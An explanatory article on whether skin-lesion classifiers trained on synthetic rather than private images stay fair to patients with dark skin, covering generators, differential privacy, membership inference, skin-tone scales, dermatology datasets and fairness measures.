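# Fairness of classifiers trained on synthetic rather than real data, with attention to underrepresented skin tones

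## Training a classifier on synthetic images in place of private ones

A computer model trained on photographs of real people can produce synthetic images close enough to those photographs to train other software. Hospitals and companies have taken an interest in this as a way to share what their image collections contain without sharing the images. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories such as "melanoma" and "harmless mole", often does worse for people who appear rarely in its training data. In collections of skin photographs, these are usually people with darker skin. Training the classifier on synthetic images instead of real ones may narrow or widen this gap.

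Suppose a dermatology department holds nine hundred photographs of skin cancers, each with a confirmed diagnosis, and only thirty show dark skin. The patients never agreed to let their photographs leave the hospital. An outside team wants to build a classifier, and the hospital would like to help. The team will need to know how well the classifier works overall and for each subgroup. A subgroup is a set of people who share a recorded attribute, such as skin type, sex or age band, and whose results the team reports separately.

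### From private photographs to a classifier

The hospital first trains a generative model on its photographs, then uses it to produce a set number of images for each diagnosis. The outside team trains its classifier on those images, using the diagnosis requested for each image as its label. The team then tests the classifier on real photographs that neither model was trained on and counts the errors.

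In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of this pipeline, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked at about the scale of the imaginary hospital. For skin, they used 375 images of basal cell carcinoma, 192 of melanoma and 357 of squamous cell carcinoma from Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of clinical photographs. For most generators, they drew three synthetic images for every real one, then trained a ResNet-18, a small and widely used image-recognition network, on the synthetic images.

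The hospital can release the generator, the synthetic images, or the classifier. A team that receives the generator can produce as many images as it likes, including more of a scarce kind. But van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023) point out in *Beyond Privacy* that a generator's internals can disclose much more about the training photographs than its output does. They also describe a compromise in which the hospital keeps the generator on its own servers and answers requests for images. Releasing a fixed set of images is simpler and lets the team inspect them, including the few that show dark skin. Releasing only the classifier gives outsiders the least information, since they can test it on their own patients but cannot see the images it learned from. The classifier can still carry traces of the original photographs, passed on through the synthetic images.

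### How the generator makes an image

Three families of generator appear in this literature. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator D scores how likely an image x is to be real. Training adjusts the two against each other, in the formula

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

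so that G's images become harder and harder to separate from the real ones. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short code and learns to rebuild the image from it; fresh codes then yield fresh images, often blurry ones. Diffusion models, the current standard for realism, learn from photographs to which the developer has added noise in small steps. The network learns to reverse the steps, and can then start from pure noise and arrive at a new picture. Any of these becomes a conditional generator if training also supplies a label or a description, so that a user can later ask for an image with a given attribute, such as melanoma on dark skin.

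Nine hundred photographs is a small set for training a large diffusion model from scratch, so the usual approach is to adapt a public model such as Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the public model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Textual inversion leaves the whole model unchanged and learns a new "word", in the numerical form the model uses for text, that makes it produce images like the private ones.

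### Why the test photographs must be real

Researchers compared training on real and synthetic data before they did so with skin images. In an early comparison focused on fairness, *FairGAN*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used 48,842 tabular records of American adults to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They conditioned a GAN on sex and added a second discriminator, which penalised the generator whenever a person's sex could be predicted from the rest of a synthetic record. They then compared three set-ups: train and test on real data, train and test on synthetic data, and train on synthetic data but test on real data. They stressed that only the third matters in practice.

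They measured unfairness as the difference between the shares of men and women whom the classifier predicted to be high earners. A simple linear classifier trained on real records reached 84.7% accuracy with a difference of 0.178. When trained on an ordinary GAN's output and tested on real records, it reached 83.6% with a difference of 0.171, so the synthetic data had reproduced the bias. Training on FairGAN's data reduced the difference to 0.046 at 82.2% accuracy, although the difference varied considerably across five generated datasets (a standard deviation of 0.042).

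The most instructive case was a cruder method that generated realistic records and assigned sex at random. The classifier looked almost perfectly fair when tested on its own synthetic records, with a difference of 0.002, but the difference on real records was 0.158. Occupation, hours and the other columns still carried information about sex, which the random labels had hidden. A classifier for skin lesions has a different aim, because rates of melanoma diagnosis should reflect who has melanoma. Even so, fairness measured on synthetic patients may be a poor guide to fairness for real ones.

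### Synthetic does not mean private

Synthetic images can expose private ones, because generators can memorise training examples and reproduce them almost exactly. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, calls the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a common and dangerous misconception. The amount of copying can vary widely. In *RELICT-NI* (2025), a study of synthetic brain scans, visual rating classed 90% of the generated CT scans as replicas of training scans, against 10% of the generated angiograms (images of blood vessels). A hospital therefore has to check its own generator rather than rely on results from another.

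The standard privacy check is a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In medicine, membership can reveal a diagnosis, as when someone learns that a neighbour's photograph was in a melanoma collection. An attack on a classifier may use the model's confidence, since models tend to be more confident on images they were trained on. If the hospital has released only synthetic images, the attacker can measure how close the nearest one is to the photograph. Other attacks need more computation because the attacker trains many imitation models, some with the photograph and some without, and checks which kind the released model resembles. Results also depend on what else the attacker has. Chung and colleagues gave their attacker part of the actual training set, which is the most demanding of the assumptions they describe.

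*Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) raises the same issue for classifiers, since good accuracy after training on synthetic data doesn't show that the original records are safe. Poor results from an attack are only mildly reassuring, because someone may develop a better one. Van Breugel and van der Schaar judged the risk from a well-trained generator to be low when the hospital publishes only the images, and noted that most attacks then did little better than guessing. They also pointed to attacks that succeed with high precision on sparsely populated regions of the data, which are more likely to contain minority groups. Thirty photographs of dark skin among nine hundred could be such a region, so the patients who would benefit most from better representation may also be the most vulnerable to these attacks.

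### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy (DP) replaces the test against known attacks with a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the output of a computation. The US standards agency's guidance on the subject, NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), treats it as a way to quantify the risk to individuals from appearing in a dataset. A randomised computation M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outcomes,

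Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so an outcome with a 1% chance when a patient's photograph is absent has at most about a 2.7% chance when it is present, ignoring δ. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which gives almost no worst-case guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues nevertheless call values below ten reasonable and values below one strong. The definition assumes an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, which real attackers seldom do. Ponomareva and colleagues also recommend running attacks on the finished data to see how much protection the larger budgets give in practice. The term δ allows for a small probability that the strict limit fails, and practitioners usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

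The strength of the privacy guarantee depends as much on what counts as one record as on ε. Most work on images protects single images. If a patient has two photographs in the collection, an ε of 1 per photograph becomes roughly 2 for the patient, so people may get quite different protection in two papers that report the same ε.

The usual way to obtain the guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that trains most neural networks. Ordinary training takes a batch of images, computes the change in the model's weights that would reduce its errors on them (the gradient), and makes a small step in that direction. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each image i and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed length C:

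gᵢ ← gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C)

It then adds up the shrunken, or "clipped", gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size B:

ḡ = (1/B) × (Σ gᵢ + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²C²I)

Clipping limits the influence of any single photograph, and the noise hides what remains of it. Tracking the privacy loss over all the steps gives the final ε. Clipping and noise both reduce accuracy, and can do so more for a small subgroup than for a large one.

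Once a computation satisfies DP, no later use of its output can weaken the guarantee unless it draws on the private data again. A hospital that trains its generator with DP-SGD can therefore release the generator, any number of images from it, and any classifier that others train on those images, all under the same ε. However, making images that must serve many later purposes is generally harder under DP than training one classifier. For diffusion models, the dominant approach is to train on public images without privacy protection and then fine-tune on the private ones with DP-SGD, so that the model has less to learn under the noise that DP-SGD adds.

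### Five ways to train the same classifier

The experiments on fairness compare some or all of five regimes.

| Regime | What the classifier trains on | Formal privacy guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Real data (the real-data baseline) | Private photographs, ordinary training | None |
| Real data with DP-SGD | Private photographs, clipped and noisy gradients | Covers the classifier |
| Synthetic data without a guarantee | Samples from an ordinary generator | None |
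| Synthetic data with a guarantee | Samples from a generator trained under DP | Covers the generator, its images and later classifiers |
| Real plus synthetic data | Private photographs and samples together | None, unless the classifier's own training adds one |

Training on synthetic data alone is called replacement, and it is what the hospital in the example needs. Training on real and synthetic data together is called augmentation, and it suits a team that already has real photographs but too few of some kind. The two are easy to confuse because both use synthetic images, but good results from augmentation cannot show that the real photographs were unnecessary.

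Adding synthetic images to the training set does not protect the private photographs in it either. *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires* (2026) reports experiments with text-to-image generators deliberately altered so that their output differed from the real images in particular ways. Classifiers trained on 100 real and 400 synthetic images per class did better on the target class than classifiers trained on the 100 real images alone. Widening the difference between real and synthetic images also made membership inference against the real ones more successful, until the difference grew so large that the classifier could treat the real images as noise and fail to learn them. The experiments show that accuracy and leakage can rise together, but because the generators were altered, the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain.

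Comparisons across the table also need some care because a classifier trained on unprotected synthetic images may well beat one trained with DP-SGD but lacks its formal privacy guarantee. Chung and colleagues compare the two by running the same kinds of membership inference attack against both, setting formal privacy budgets aside. This helps someone choosing between methods today, but it measures only particular attacks, whereas DP limits all of them. A like-for-like test of replacement under DP would use the same ε, δ and definition of a record for the generator and the DP-SGD classifier.

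### What data the generator has used

A generator can turn thirty photographs of dark skin into three thousand. It cannot thereby discover how melanoma looks on the dark-skinned patients whom the hospital never photographed. The principle behind this is the data processing inequality, which Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply to synthetic data for language models. Let X be the thing one wants to learn about, D the data collected, and Z a model whose training drew on D and nothing else that bears on X. Then

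I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I measures the information that one quantity carries about another. Random sampling does not raise the limit. An outside signal S does, and the limit becomes I(X; D) + I(X; S | D), the second term being whatever S reveals about X that D did not. Li and colleagues have in mind signals such as proof checkers and fixed teacher models. For the hospital, the obvious candidate is a public image model that has already learned from a vast number of other pictures.

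The inequality limits the information in synthetic images, but they can still improve a classifier's accuracy. A classifier may not extract everything that thirty photographs contain, and synthetic variations can help it extract more. Van Breugel and van der Schaar offer two tentative explanations for why augmentation works when it adds no prior knowledge. Images may vary along far fewer dimensions than their pixel counts suggest, which would let a generator fill in sparse regions plausibly. Alternatively, the extra examples may simply keep the classifier from overfitting, much as adding noise to its inputs would.

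Simpler remedies can sometimes work as well as adding synthetic data. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026) compared 91 methods for adding synthetic examples of a rare class with the best of three simpler options: leaving the data unchanged, giving the rare class more weight, or moving the classifier's decision threshold. The median gain was below 0.01 in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. Most of the data were medical and financial tables, and the minorities were rare outcomes rather than groups of people, so the result may not hold for photographs, especially when the generator draws on knowledge from outside the dataset. Still, it suggests that a trial of synthetic dark-skin images should include, for comparison, a classifier that gives extra weight to the real ones.

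The generator's outside knowledge also complicates the comparison. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with relevant real images retrieved from LAION-2B, the huge public collection of captioned images that Stable Diffusion learned from. On a test of recognising aircraft models, an existing image model scored 64.9%. Fine-tuning on 139,000 synthetic images raised this to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved real images raised it to 82.7%. Across five tasks, synthetic images never did better than an equal number of retrieved ones. Geng and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to visual artefacts and to wrong details in the objects shown, which would be a worrying kind of error in images of lesions. The hospital's own photographs can't be retrieved, and they accept that synthetic data is still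 valuable where privacy prevents access to the source. But a team could train directly on any public dermatology images that went into the generator.

The generators in Chung and colleagues' benchmark differed in their pretraining. The LoRA and textual inversion versions started from Stable Diffusion, the GAN started from a model of human faces, and the variational autoencoder and one diffusion model were trained from scratch. One of the DP methods started with a separate portion of the dataset that supplied the private images. The classifier had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large public set of everyday photographs. A difference between two rows of such a benchmark may therefore reflect the method, the privacy protection or the other images used in training. If a classifier trained on synthetic images does better on dark skin than the real-data baseline, the generator may have made good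 use of the hospital's thirty photographs, or it may have drawn on public images that the baseline never had. Distinguishing these explanations requires a baseline with access to the same public data.

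## How skin tone is recorded and which datasets test it

Comparing a classifier's results on light and dark skin requires a skin tone label for each photograph. The hospital in the example could take the labels from its clinic notes, ask people to judge the photographs, or calculate them from the pixels. These methods often give different labels, and public test datasets do not all use the same one.

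### Three measures of skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale sorts people into six skin types by how their skin reacts to sunlight, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which covers the darkest skin. According to *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022), the scale was first used to help plan treatment with ultraviolet light. In the clinic, a dermatologist judges the type from the patient's skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn. AI researchers use the scale to measure skin colour and usually assign the type from a photograph, which may show only a small patch of skin under a single lamp.

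The scale's origins help explain why it is coarse for dark skin. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the scale first described how mainly white populations respond to the sun, and its original wording mentions no skin colours beyond white, brown and black. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) also criticises the scale for separating light tones more finely than dark ones. Two patients with visibly different shades of deep brown skin may therefore share a type.

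The Monk Skin Tone scale, designed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten steps and records only how skin looks. It covers the range of human skin more evenly, though critics say that it has gaps in its tones and that its colours vary between printed copies. Ten steps are also harder to apply than six. When Lu (2025), in *TrueSkin*, tried the Monk scale and an older 36-step scale, annotators reached a valid consensus on fewer than 30% of the images. Lu settled on six classes based only on appearance, from "pale" to "dark".

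The individual typology angle (ITA) is a number calculated from two of the three values in CIELAB, a standard system for describing colours. These are lightness L\*, which runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b\*, which is higher for yellower colours.

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

Skin with L\* = 65 and b\* = 15 has an ITA of arctan(1), or 45 degrees. If L\* falls to 45 and b\* stays the same, the ITA is about −18 degrees, so a lower ITA means darker skin. The formula ignores the third CIELAB value, which runs from green to red. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, attribute systematic errors to this omission.

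Researchers often convert the angle to a Fitzpatrick type, but they have no agreed cut-offs. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, compared two sets of cut-offs. The two examples above would be types II and VI under the set adapted from earlier work, but types I and V under the set fitted to the study's own images.

None of these measures records race or ethnicity. Racial categories depend on social conventions that vary by place, and people in one ethnic group can have a wide range of skin tones. To build a test set at Stanford for *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) searched the hospital's records for patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, then determined each patient's Fitzpatrick type separately.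 They accepted patients of any race for the light-skinned comparison group. The distinction between skin tone and race or ethnicity affects what a hospital should do about a gap in accuracy. Better photographs may help if lesions stand out poorly against dark skin, but will not if patients from one ethnic group tend to arrive with more advanced disease.

### How far the labels agree

In their 2022 study, Groh and colleagues asked three board-certified dermatologists to assign Fitzpatrick types to 320 images from dermatology textbooks. Two labelling companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, gave the same images to crowds of workers. An algorithm picked out the pixels that looked like healthy skin, calculated their ITA and converted it to a type. The table shows how closely each method matched the individual dermatologists.

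| Compared with a dermatologist | Same type | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI's crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs' crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| ITA from pixels | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

Two dermatologists looking at the same photograph chose the same Fitzpatrick type only about half the time, so an estimated type is at best approximate. The crowds did nearly as well as the dermatologists, but Scale AI had at least 378 judgements for each textbook image. With three randomly chosen judgements per image, the crowd's correlation with one of the dermatologists was 0.74, and with twelve it was 0.84. Scale AI typically gathered four judgements per image when it labelled a much larger public collection.

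Crowds also struggled with some photographs. In the larger collection, the two companies' labels differed by more than one type for about 9% of images. Groh and colleagues showed 70 of these to the dermatologists. The correlations between the dermatologists' labels fell to between 0.59 and 0.66, and those between the crowds' and dermatologists' labels were between 0.32 and 0.63. A hospital could use such disagreements to decide which photographs a dermatologist should review.

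Annotators also disagree when they use finer scales. Matias and colleagues had three people apply the Monk scale to photographs of 1,000 individuals, and on average they chose the same step 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. A one-step difference can matter because researchers often pool Fitzpatrick types I–II, III–IV and V–VI, so a patient whom one annotator calls type IV and another calls type V is in the dark-skin group only under the second label. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of face images, merged types III and IV, the middle of the Fitzpatrick scale, because its three non-expert annotators so rarely agreed on them.

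The ITA algorithm did worst even though Groh and colleagues had chosen its cut-offs to fit the dermatologists' labels as closely as possible. It sometimes mistook white underwear for skin. Much of the difficulty seems to come from estimating the angle from ordinary pixels. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (Benčević, Romić and colleagues, 2026) compared pixel-based estimates with readings from a colorimeter, which measures skin colour directly. The study used Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset*, which covers 64 patients spread evenly across the six Fitzpatrick types. Its images are close-ups taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that doctors use to examine lesions.

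Repeated colorimeter readings scored 98% on a measure of agreement where 100% is perfect. Two earlier methods that summarise pixel colours scored 44% and 58% against the colorimeter, while a neural network trained on colorimeter readings scored 94%. This suggests that skin tone can be measured from images if the software accounts for how the camera distorts colour. But all 64 patients came from one hospital, and the network may be less accurate on images from other clinics. The dataset is also of limited use for testing diagnosis because all its lesions are presumed benign.

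### Lighting, cameras and reversed scales

Lu separates a person's true skin tone from the tone that appears in a picture. In one of Lu's examples, strong red light covers most of a woman's face, and only a small area outside it shows that her skin is pale. Matias and colleagues warn that intense light can make a person at step 10 of the Monk scale look like step 3. In medical photographs, the disease may also change the colour of the skin around it.

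This helps explain an observation by Watanabe, Frolov and colleagues in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers*. They arranged real melanoma photographs from the MILK10k collection in a grid by Fitzpatrick type and made a similar grid of synthetic ones. Neither grid grew steadily darker from type I to type VI, which they attribute to lighting, camera settings and how much of the picture the lesion takes up.

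A reversed skin-tone scale may be another cause. ISIC, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, hosts MILK10k and describes its skin-tone labels as running from 0 for very dark to 5 for very light. This scale was deliberately kept separate from Fitzpatrick's, which runs in the opposite direction. Anyone who renumbered 0 to 5 as I to VI would label the darkest patients type I. The observation is therefore weak evidence about Fitzpatrick labels unless the conversion was sound. A reversed scale would be a serious fault in a conditional generator, because a user who asked for melanoma on type VI skin would get images of the lightest skin.

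### Fitzpatrick17k

Much of the research on skin tone and classifiers uses Fitzpatrick17k, including the benchmark by Chung and colleagues that provides the imaginary hospital's scale. Groh and colleagues assembled the dataset's 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions from two online dermatology atlases in 2021. Scale AI's workers assigned Fitzpatrick types from the photographs, putting 7,755 images in types I–II, 6,089 in III–IV and 2,168 in V–VI. They could not judge the other 565. Centaur Labs' workers later labelled the same images and placed only 1,387 of those 2,168 in types V–VI. The size of the dark-skin group therefore depends heavily on which company's labels a researcher uses.

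Images of dark skin are even scarcer within a single diagnosis. For 25 of the 114 conditions, the collection has no images of type VI skin. Sagers, Groh and colleagues (2022), in *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models*, counted 460 images of basal cell carcinoma, of which 24 showed type V skin and 7 showed type VI. Dark skin was slightly better represented among the 536 images of squamous cell carcinoma, with 40 of type V and 23 of type VI. A random fifth of the basal cell carcinoma images, set aside for testing, would typically include one or two of type VI.

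The diagnoses are also uncertain because they come from the atlases rather than confirmed biopsies. When a dermatologist checked a random sample of 504 images, 69.0% clearly showed the condition on the label and 3.4% had the wrong label. The rest were less clear-cut.

Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found further problems with Fitzpatrick17k. They searched for near-identical images with software and examined the 1,425 most similar pairs by eye. About 98% were duplicates, often the same photograph with a different crop or resolution. In 803 of the pairs, the two images had different Fitzpatrick types, and in 199 of those the labels were more than one type apart. The diagnoses differed in 93 pairs. Copies of one photograph were labelled both type I and type V. The dataset also includes pictures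 of plants, animals and microscope slides that are not marked as irrelevant.

If one copy of a duplicated image goes into the generator's training set and another into the test set, the test no longer measures performance on unseen patients. Duplicates within the training set also weaken a per-image privacy guarantee, as does a second photograph of the same patient. Abhishek and colleagues also point out that the original benchmark used the same images to choose a version of its classifier and to report its accuracy. Their cleaned collection, Fitzpatrick17k-C, keeps about 11,400 images and has separate test images.

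Skin tone may also affect other labels. SkinCon, a dataset derived partly from Fitzpatrick17k, records visible signs such as redness and scaling. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) compared light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds that annotators had marked redness were about one-sixth as high on dark skin, while the odds for darkened patches were about six times as high. There was no evidence of a difference for scaling or small raised bumps. Annotators may have overlooked redness on dark skin, or the photographs may not have shown it. Either way, a classifier or generator trained on these labels could learn to associate redness with light skin.

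Fitzpatrick17k is useful for comparing methods across many conditions and a wide range of skin types. It is much less suited to showing that a classifier reliably detects cancer on dark skin, because it has few images of cancer on dark skin and its diagnoses were not confirmed by biopsy.

### Diverse Dermatology Images and MILK10k

Daneshjou and colleagues built Diverse Dermatology Images because no public benchmark had biopsy-proven cancers on dark skin. The dataset has 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford biopsied between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 208 show skin types I–II, 241 show types III–IV and 207 show types V–VI. Its skin type labels are more reliable than most because the researchers used notes from in-person visits as well as photographs, and two dermatologists settled any discrepancies, which arose in fewer than 1% of cases.

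For each lesion on type V–VI skin, the researchers looked for one on type I–II skin with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age, photographed within the same three-year period. If they could not find an exact match, they used the nearest available. This makes the light and dark groups unusually comparable. The researchers did not match the middle group this way, so a difference between it and either of the others may reflect the mix of patients.

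The biopsies matter because even experts can misdiagnose from photographs alone. When three dermatologists judged the pictures without the biopsy results, they detected 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. A benchmark labelled from such judgements would contain more errors for patients with darker skin.

The main weakness of Diverse Dermatology Images is its size. Only 48 of the images of types V–VI show cancer, so one extra missed case lowers the detection rate for those skin types by about two percentage points. All the images come from one institution, and a larger share show ambiguous but harmless lesions than a clinic would see, because doctors do not usually biopsy obviously harmless ones. The set works well as an outside test of a finished classifier, but it is too small for training one from scratch.

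MILK10k is much larger. ISIC lists 10,480 images of 5,240 lesions, with a close-up and a dermatoscopic image of each. Doctors had biopsied or removed 95.7% of the lesions. The images come from contributors in Austria, Turkey, Australia, the United States and North Macedonia, and most of the patients have mid-range skin tones. Benčević and colleagues' skin-tone software placed fewer than 1% of the patients in types V–VI. That estimate may be too low, since the software rated type VI skin almost one type too light on average in the Memorial Sloan Kettering images. The software also placed fewer than 1% in types V–VI in ISIC 2020, a standard melanoma collection of 33,126 images with no skin-tone labels.

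MILK10k has reliable diagnoses and lets researchers compare two kinds of image of the same lesion. It can support conclusions about light and medium skin, but it probably has too few dark-skinned patients to support firm conclusions about dark skin.

### SCIN and PASSION

Two newer collections draw on sources other than hospital archives in Europe and the United States. One of them, SCIN, contains more than 10,000 photographs that members of the American public took of their own skin conditions. It has both Fitzpatrick and Monk labels, so researchers can check whether a result depends on the scale. Everyday photographs are also suitable for testing software meant for home use. However, Lu calculates that SCIN's skin tones are less evenly distributed than Fitzpatrick17k's, and the photographs have no accompanying biopsy results.

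PASSION contains photographs of patients in sub-Saharan Africa, where most people have dark skin. It focuses on common conditions such as eczema, scabies, impetigo and fungal infections. A classifier's results on PASSION are therefore informative about these conditions on dark skin, but not about melanoma. The dataset also has too few photographs of light skin for a good comparison, and comparing its results with those from a European dataset would mix differences in skin tone with differences in cameras, clinics and diseases.

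### Face datasets

Face datasets are far larger than most medical ones, which makes them popular for studying privacy and fairness in generators. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (Archbold, Hassan and Cheung, 2026) uses two of the best known. One of them, CelebA, has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with labels for 40 attributes such as smiling, eyeglasses and hair colour. Only one label, "pale skin", concerns skin tone, and an image without it could show anything from a light tan to the darkest skin. CelebA is therefore useful for testing whether a method harms rare attributes in general, but of little use for testing how it affects dark skin.

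FairFace has 108,501 images with labels for seven racial groups, two sexes and nine age bands. It allows comparisons between racial groups, but a gap in classifier performance between faces labelled Black and faces labelled White could come from facial features, hairstyles or photographic conditions as well as skin tone. FairFace also cannot show how well a method for generating synthetic images preserves the appearance of a disease.

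Matias and colleagues built a dataset to study skin tone, with 42,313 images of 3,564 people. One expert assigned each person one step on the Monk scale for all their photographs, so the label does not change with the lighting. The researchers then trained a model to predict the step and ran it on CelebA, FairFace and other face datasets. None of these datasets, including those built for fairness research, had a substantial share of faces with a predicted step of 6 to 10. The model predicted the exact step for only 43% of its test images but came within one step for 87%, so the overall shortage is more credible than the exact share at any step. Some of the model's training images also came from CelebA and FairFace.

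Their experiments show that a test can greatly overstate a model's performance when the same person appears in both the training and the test images. A version of the model trained on such a split scored 90.5%, averaged over the ten steps, but 35.6% on people who were not in the training images. When the researchers put all of each person's photographs in either the training set or the test set, the two scores were 44.9% and 40.0%. The same precaution applies to patients with several photographs of one lesion.

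Lu's TrueSkin dataset has 7,299 images of people in varied lighting, many of them showing more than the face. Six annotators labelled each image, and Lu kept only those on which at least four agreed. This makes the labels more consistent but probably removes many of the hardest cases. The real photographs are less balanced across skin tones than the dataset as a whole. An image generator produced 5,509 of the images, including 1,563 of the 1,701 in the darkest class, which leaves only 138 real photographs for testing on that class.

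## What counts as a fair result, and how many test images it takes to show one

Once the outside team has real test photographs labeled with skin type and diagnosis, it can score its classifier. It first has to choose a measure, and two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same synthetic data. It also has to judge how much the score depends on which patients happen to be in the test set. The score can vary a lot for dark skin, where a team may have only a few dozen photographs.

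### Accuracy and sensitivity

Subgroup accuracy is the share of a subgroup's test images that the classifier gets right. It is easy to explain and uses every image, but it depends on how common the disease is among those images. Suppose a classifier flags 70% of cancers and clears 90% of harmless lesions on every skin type. If half the light-skin test images show cancer, its accuracy on them is 80%. If a tenth of the dark-skin test images show cancer, its accuracy on them is 88%. The classifier works equally well on both groups, and the eight-point difference comes entirely from the mix of cases.

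The 70% in this example is the classifier's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags. The 90% is its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Neither depends on how common the disease is, and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports both alongside accuracy. A missed melanoma usually does more harm than a false alarm, so sensitivity is the natural first measure for skin cancer. Specificity is still needed, because a classifier that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity in every subgroup. Sensitivity is also measured on fewer images, because only those that show cancer count toward it.

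Many medical studies also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers can calculate it without choosing a threshold, the score at which the classifier gives a warning, but a clinic has to choose one. If a classifier gives lower scores to every image of dark skin, it may rank those images perfectly among themselves and still miss most of the cancers in them when the same threshold is used for everyone.

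### Comparing subgroups

The fairness gap is the difference between the best and worst subgroup scores, and worst-group performance is the lowest subgroup score. Both are calculated from one classifier's scores, so neither shows how performance changed when synthetic images replaced real ones.

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, offer a definition that does. Let D be the real training data and D̃ the synthetic data made from it. Let f be the training procedure, Tₖ the real test data for subgroup k, and u a score such as accuracy. In this slightly simplified notation, a generator has no disparate impact if, for every pair of subgroups k and s,

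|[u(f(D̃), Tₖ) − u(f(D), Tₖ)] − [u(f(D̃), Tₛ) − u(f(D), Tₛ)]| ≤ τ

Each square bracket holds the change in one subgroup's score when synthetic data replace real data. The two changes may differ by at most the tolerance τ, and the strictest version sets τ to zero. In US discrimination law, "disparate impact" instead refers to a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group.

The table shows the three measures for two groups. The real-data baseline scores 80% on group A and 70% on group B, and the other rows show results that training on three different sets of synthetic images might give.

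| Training data | Group A | Group B | Fairness gap | Worst group | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 70% | – |
| Synthetic images | 75% | 72% | 3 points | 72% | 7 points |
| Synthetic images | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 60% | 10 points |
| Synthetic images | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 65% | 0 points |

If group A's score falls from 80% to 75% and group B's rises from 70% to 72%, the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 3. Most people would probably call this a step towards fairness, but it is disparate impact by the strict definition because the two groups' changes differ by seven points.

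Scores of 60% and 60% close the gap by making everyone worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. This is a danger with synthetic data, which often lower overall accuracy, and a paper that reports only the gap could present the loss as a success. With scores of 75% and 65%, there is no disparate impact because both groups have lost the same five points, but the original gap remains. Andrey and colleagues warn that a generator without disparate impact need not lead to equally accurate results across groups.

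The best argument for using the fairness gap is that patients are entitled to know whether a classifier works less well for them than for others, whatever the cause. However, the gap doesn't measure how well the classifier performs, and with six skin types it depends only on the types with the best and worst results.

Worst-group performance is the best protection against levelling down, because a team that picks the classifier with the highest minimum score would never choose one that scores 60% on both groups over the baseline, which scores 80% on group A and 70% on group B. But the team would choose one that scores 71% on both, even though group A loses nine points and group B gains only one. The worst score also tends to come from a small subgroup, so it may be the least certain figure in the study.

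The definition from Andrey and colleagues isolates the effect of replacing real images with synthetic ones, which a hospital needs to know before it releases synthetic images instead. But it uses the real-data baseline as the standard, and Andrey and colleagues say that their approach assumes the real data are sound. This assumption is awkward for skin photographs, because the shortage of dark skin in the real data is part of the problem. The formula also takes an absolute value, so it counts seven points in favour of the worse-off group the same as seven points against it. Equal changes in points may also differ in practice. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles a group's errors, while a fall from 70% to 65% raises them by a sixth.

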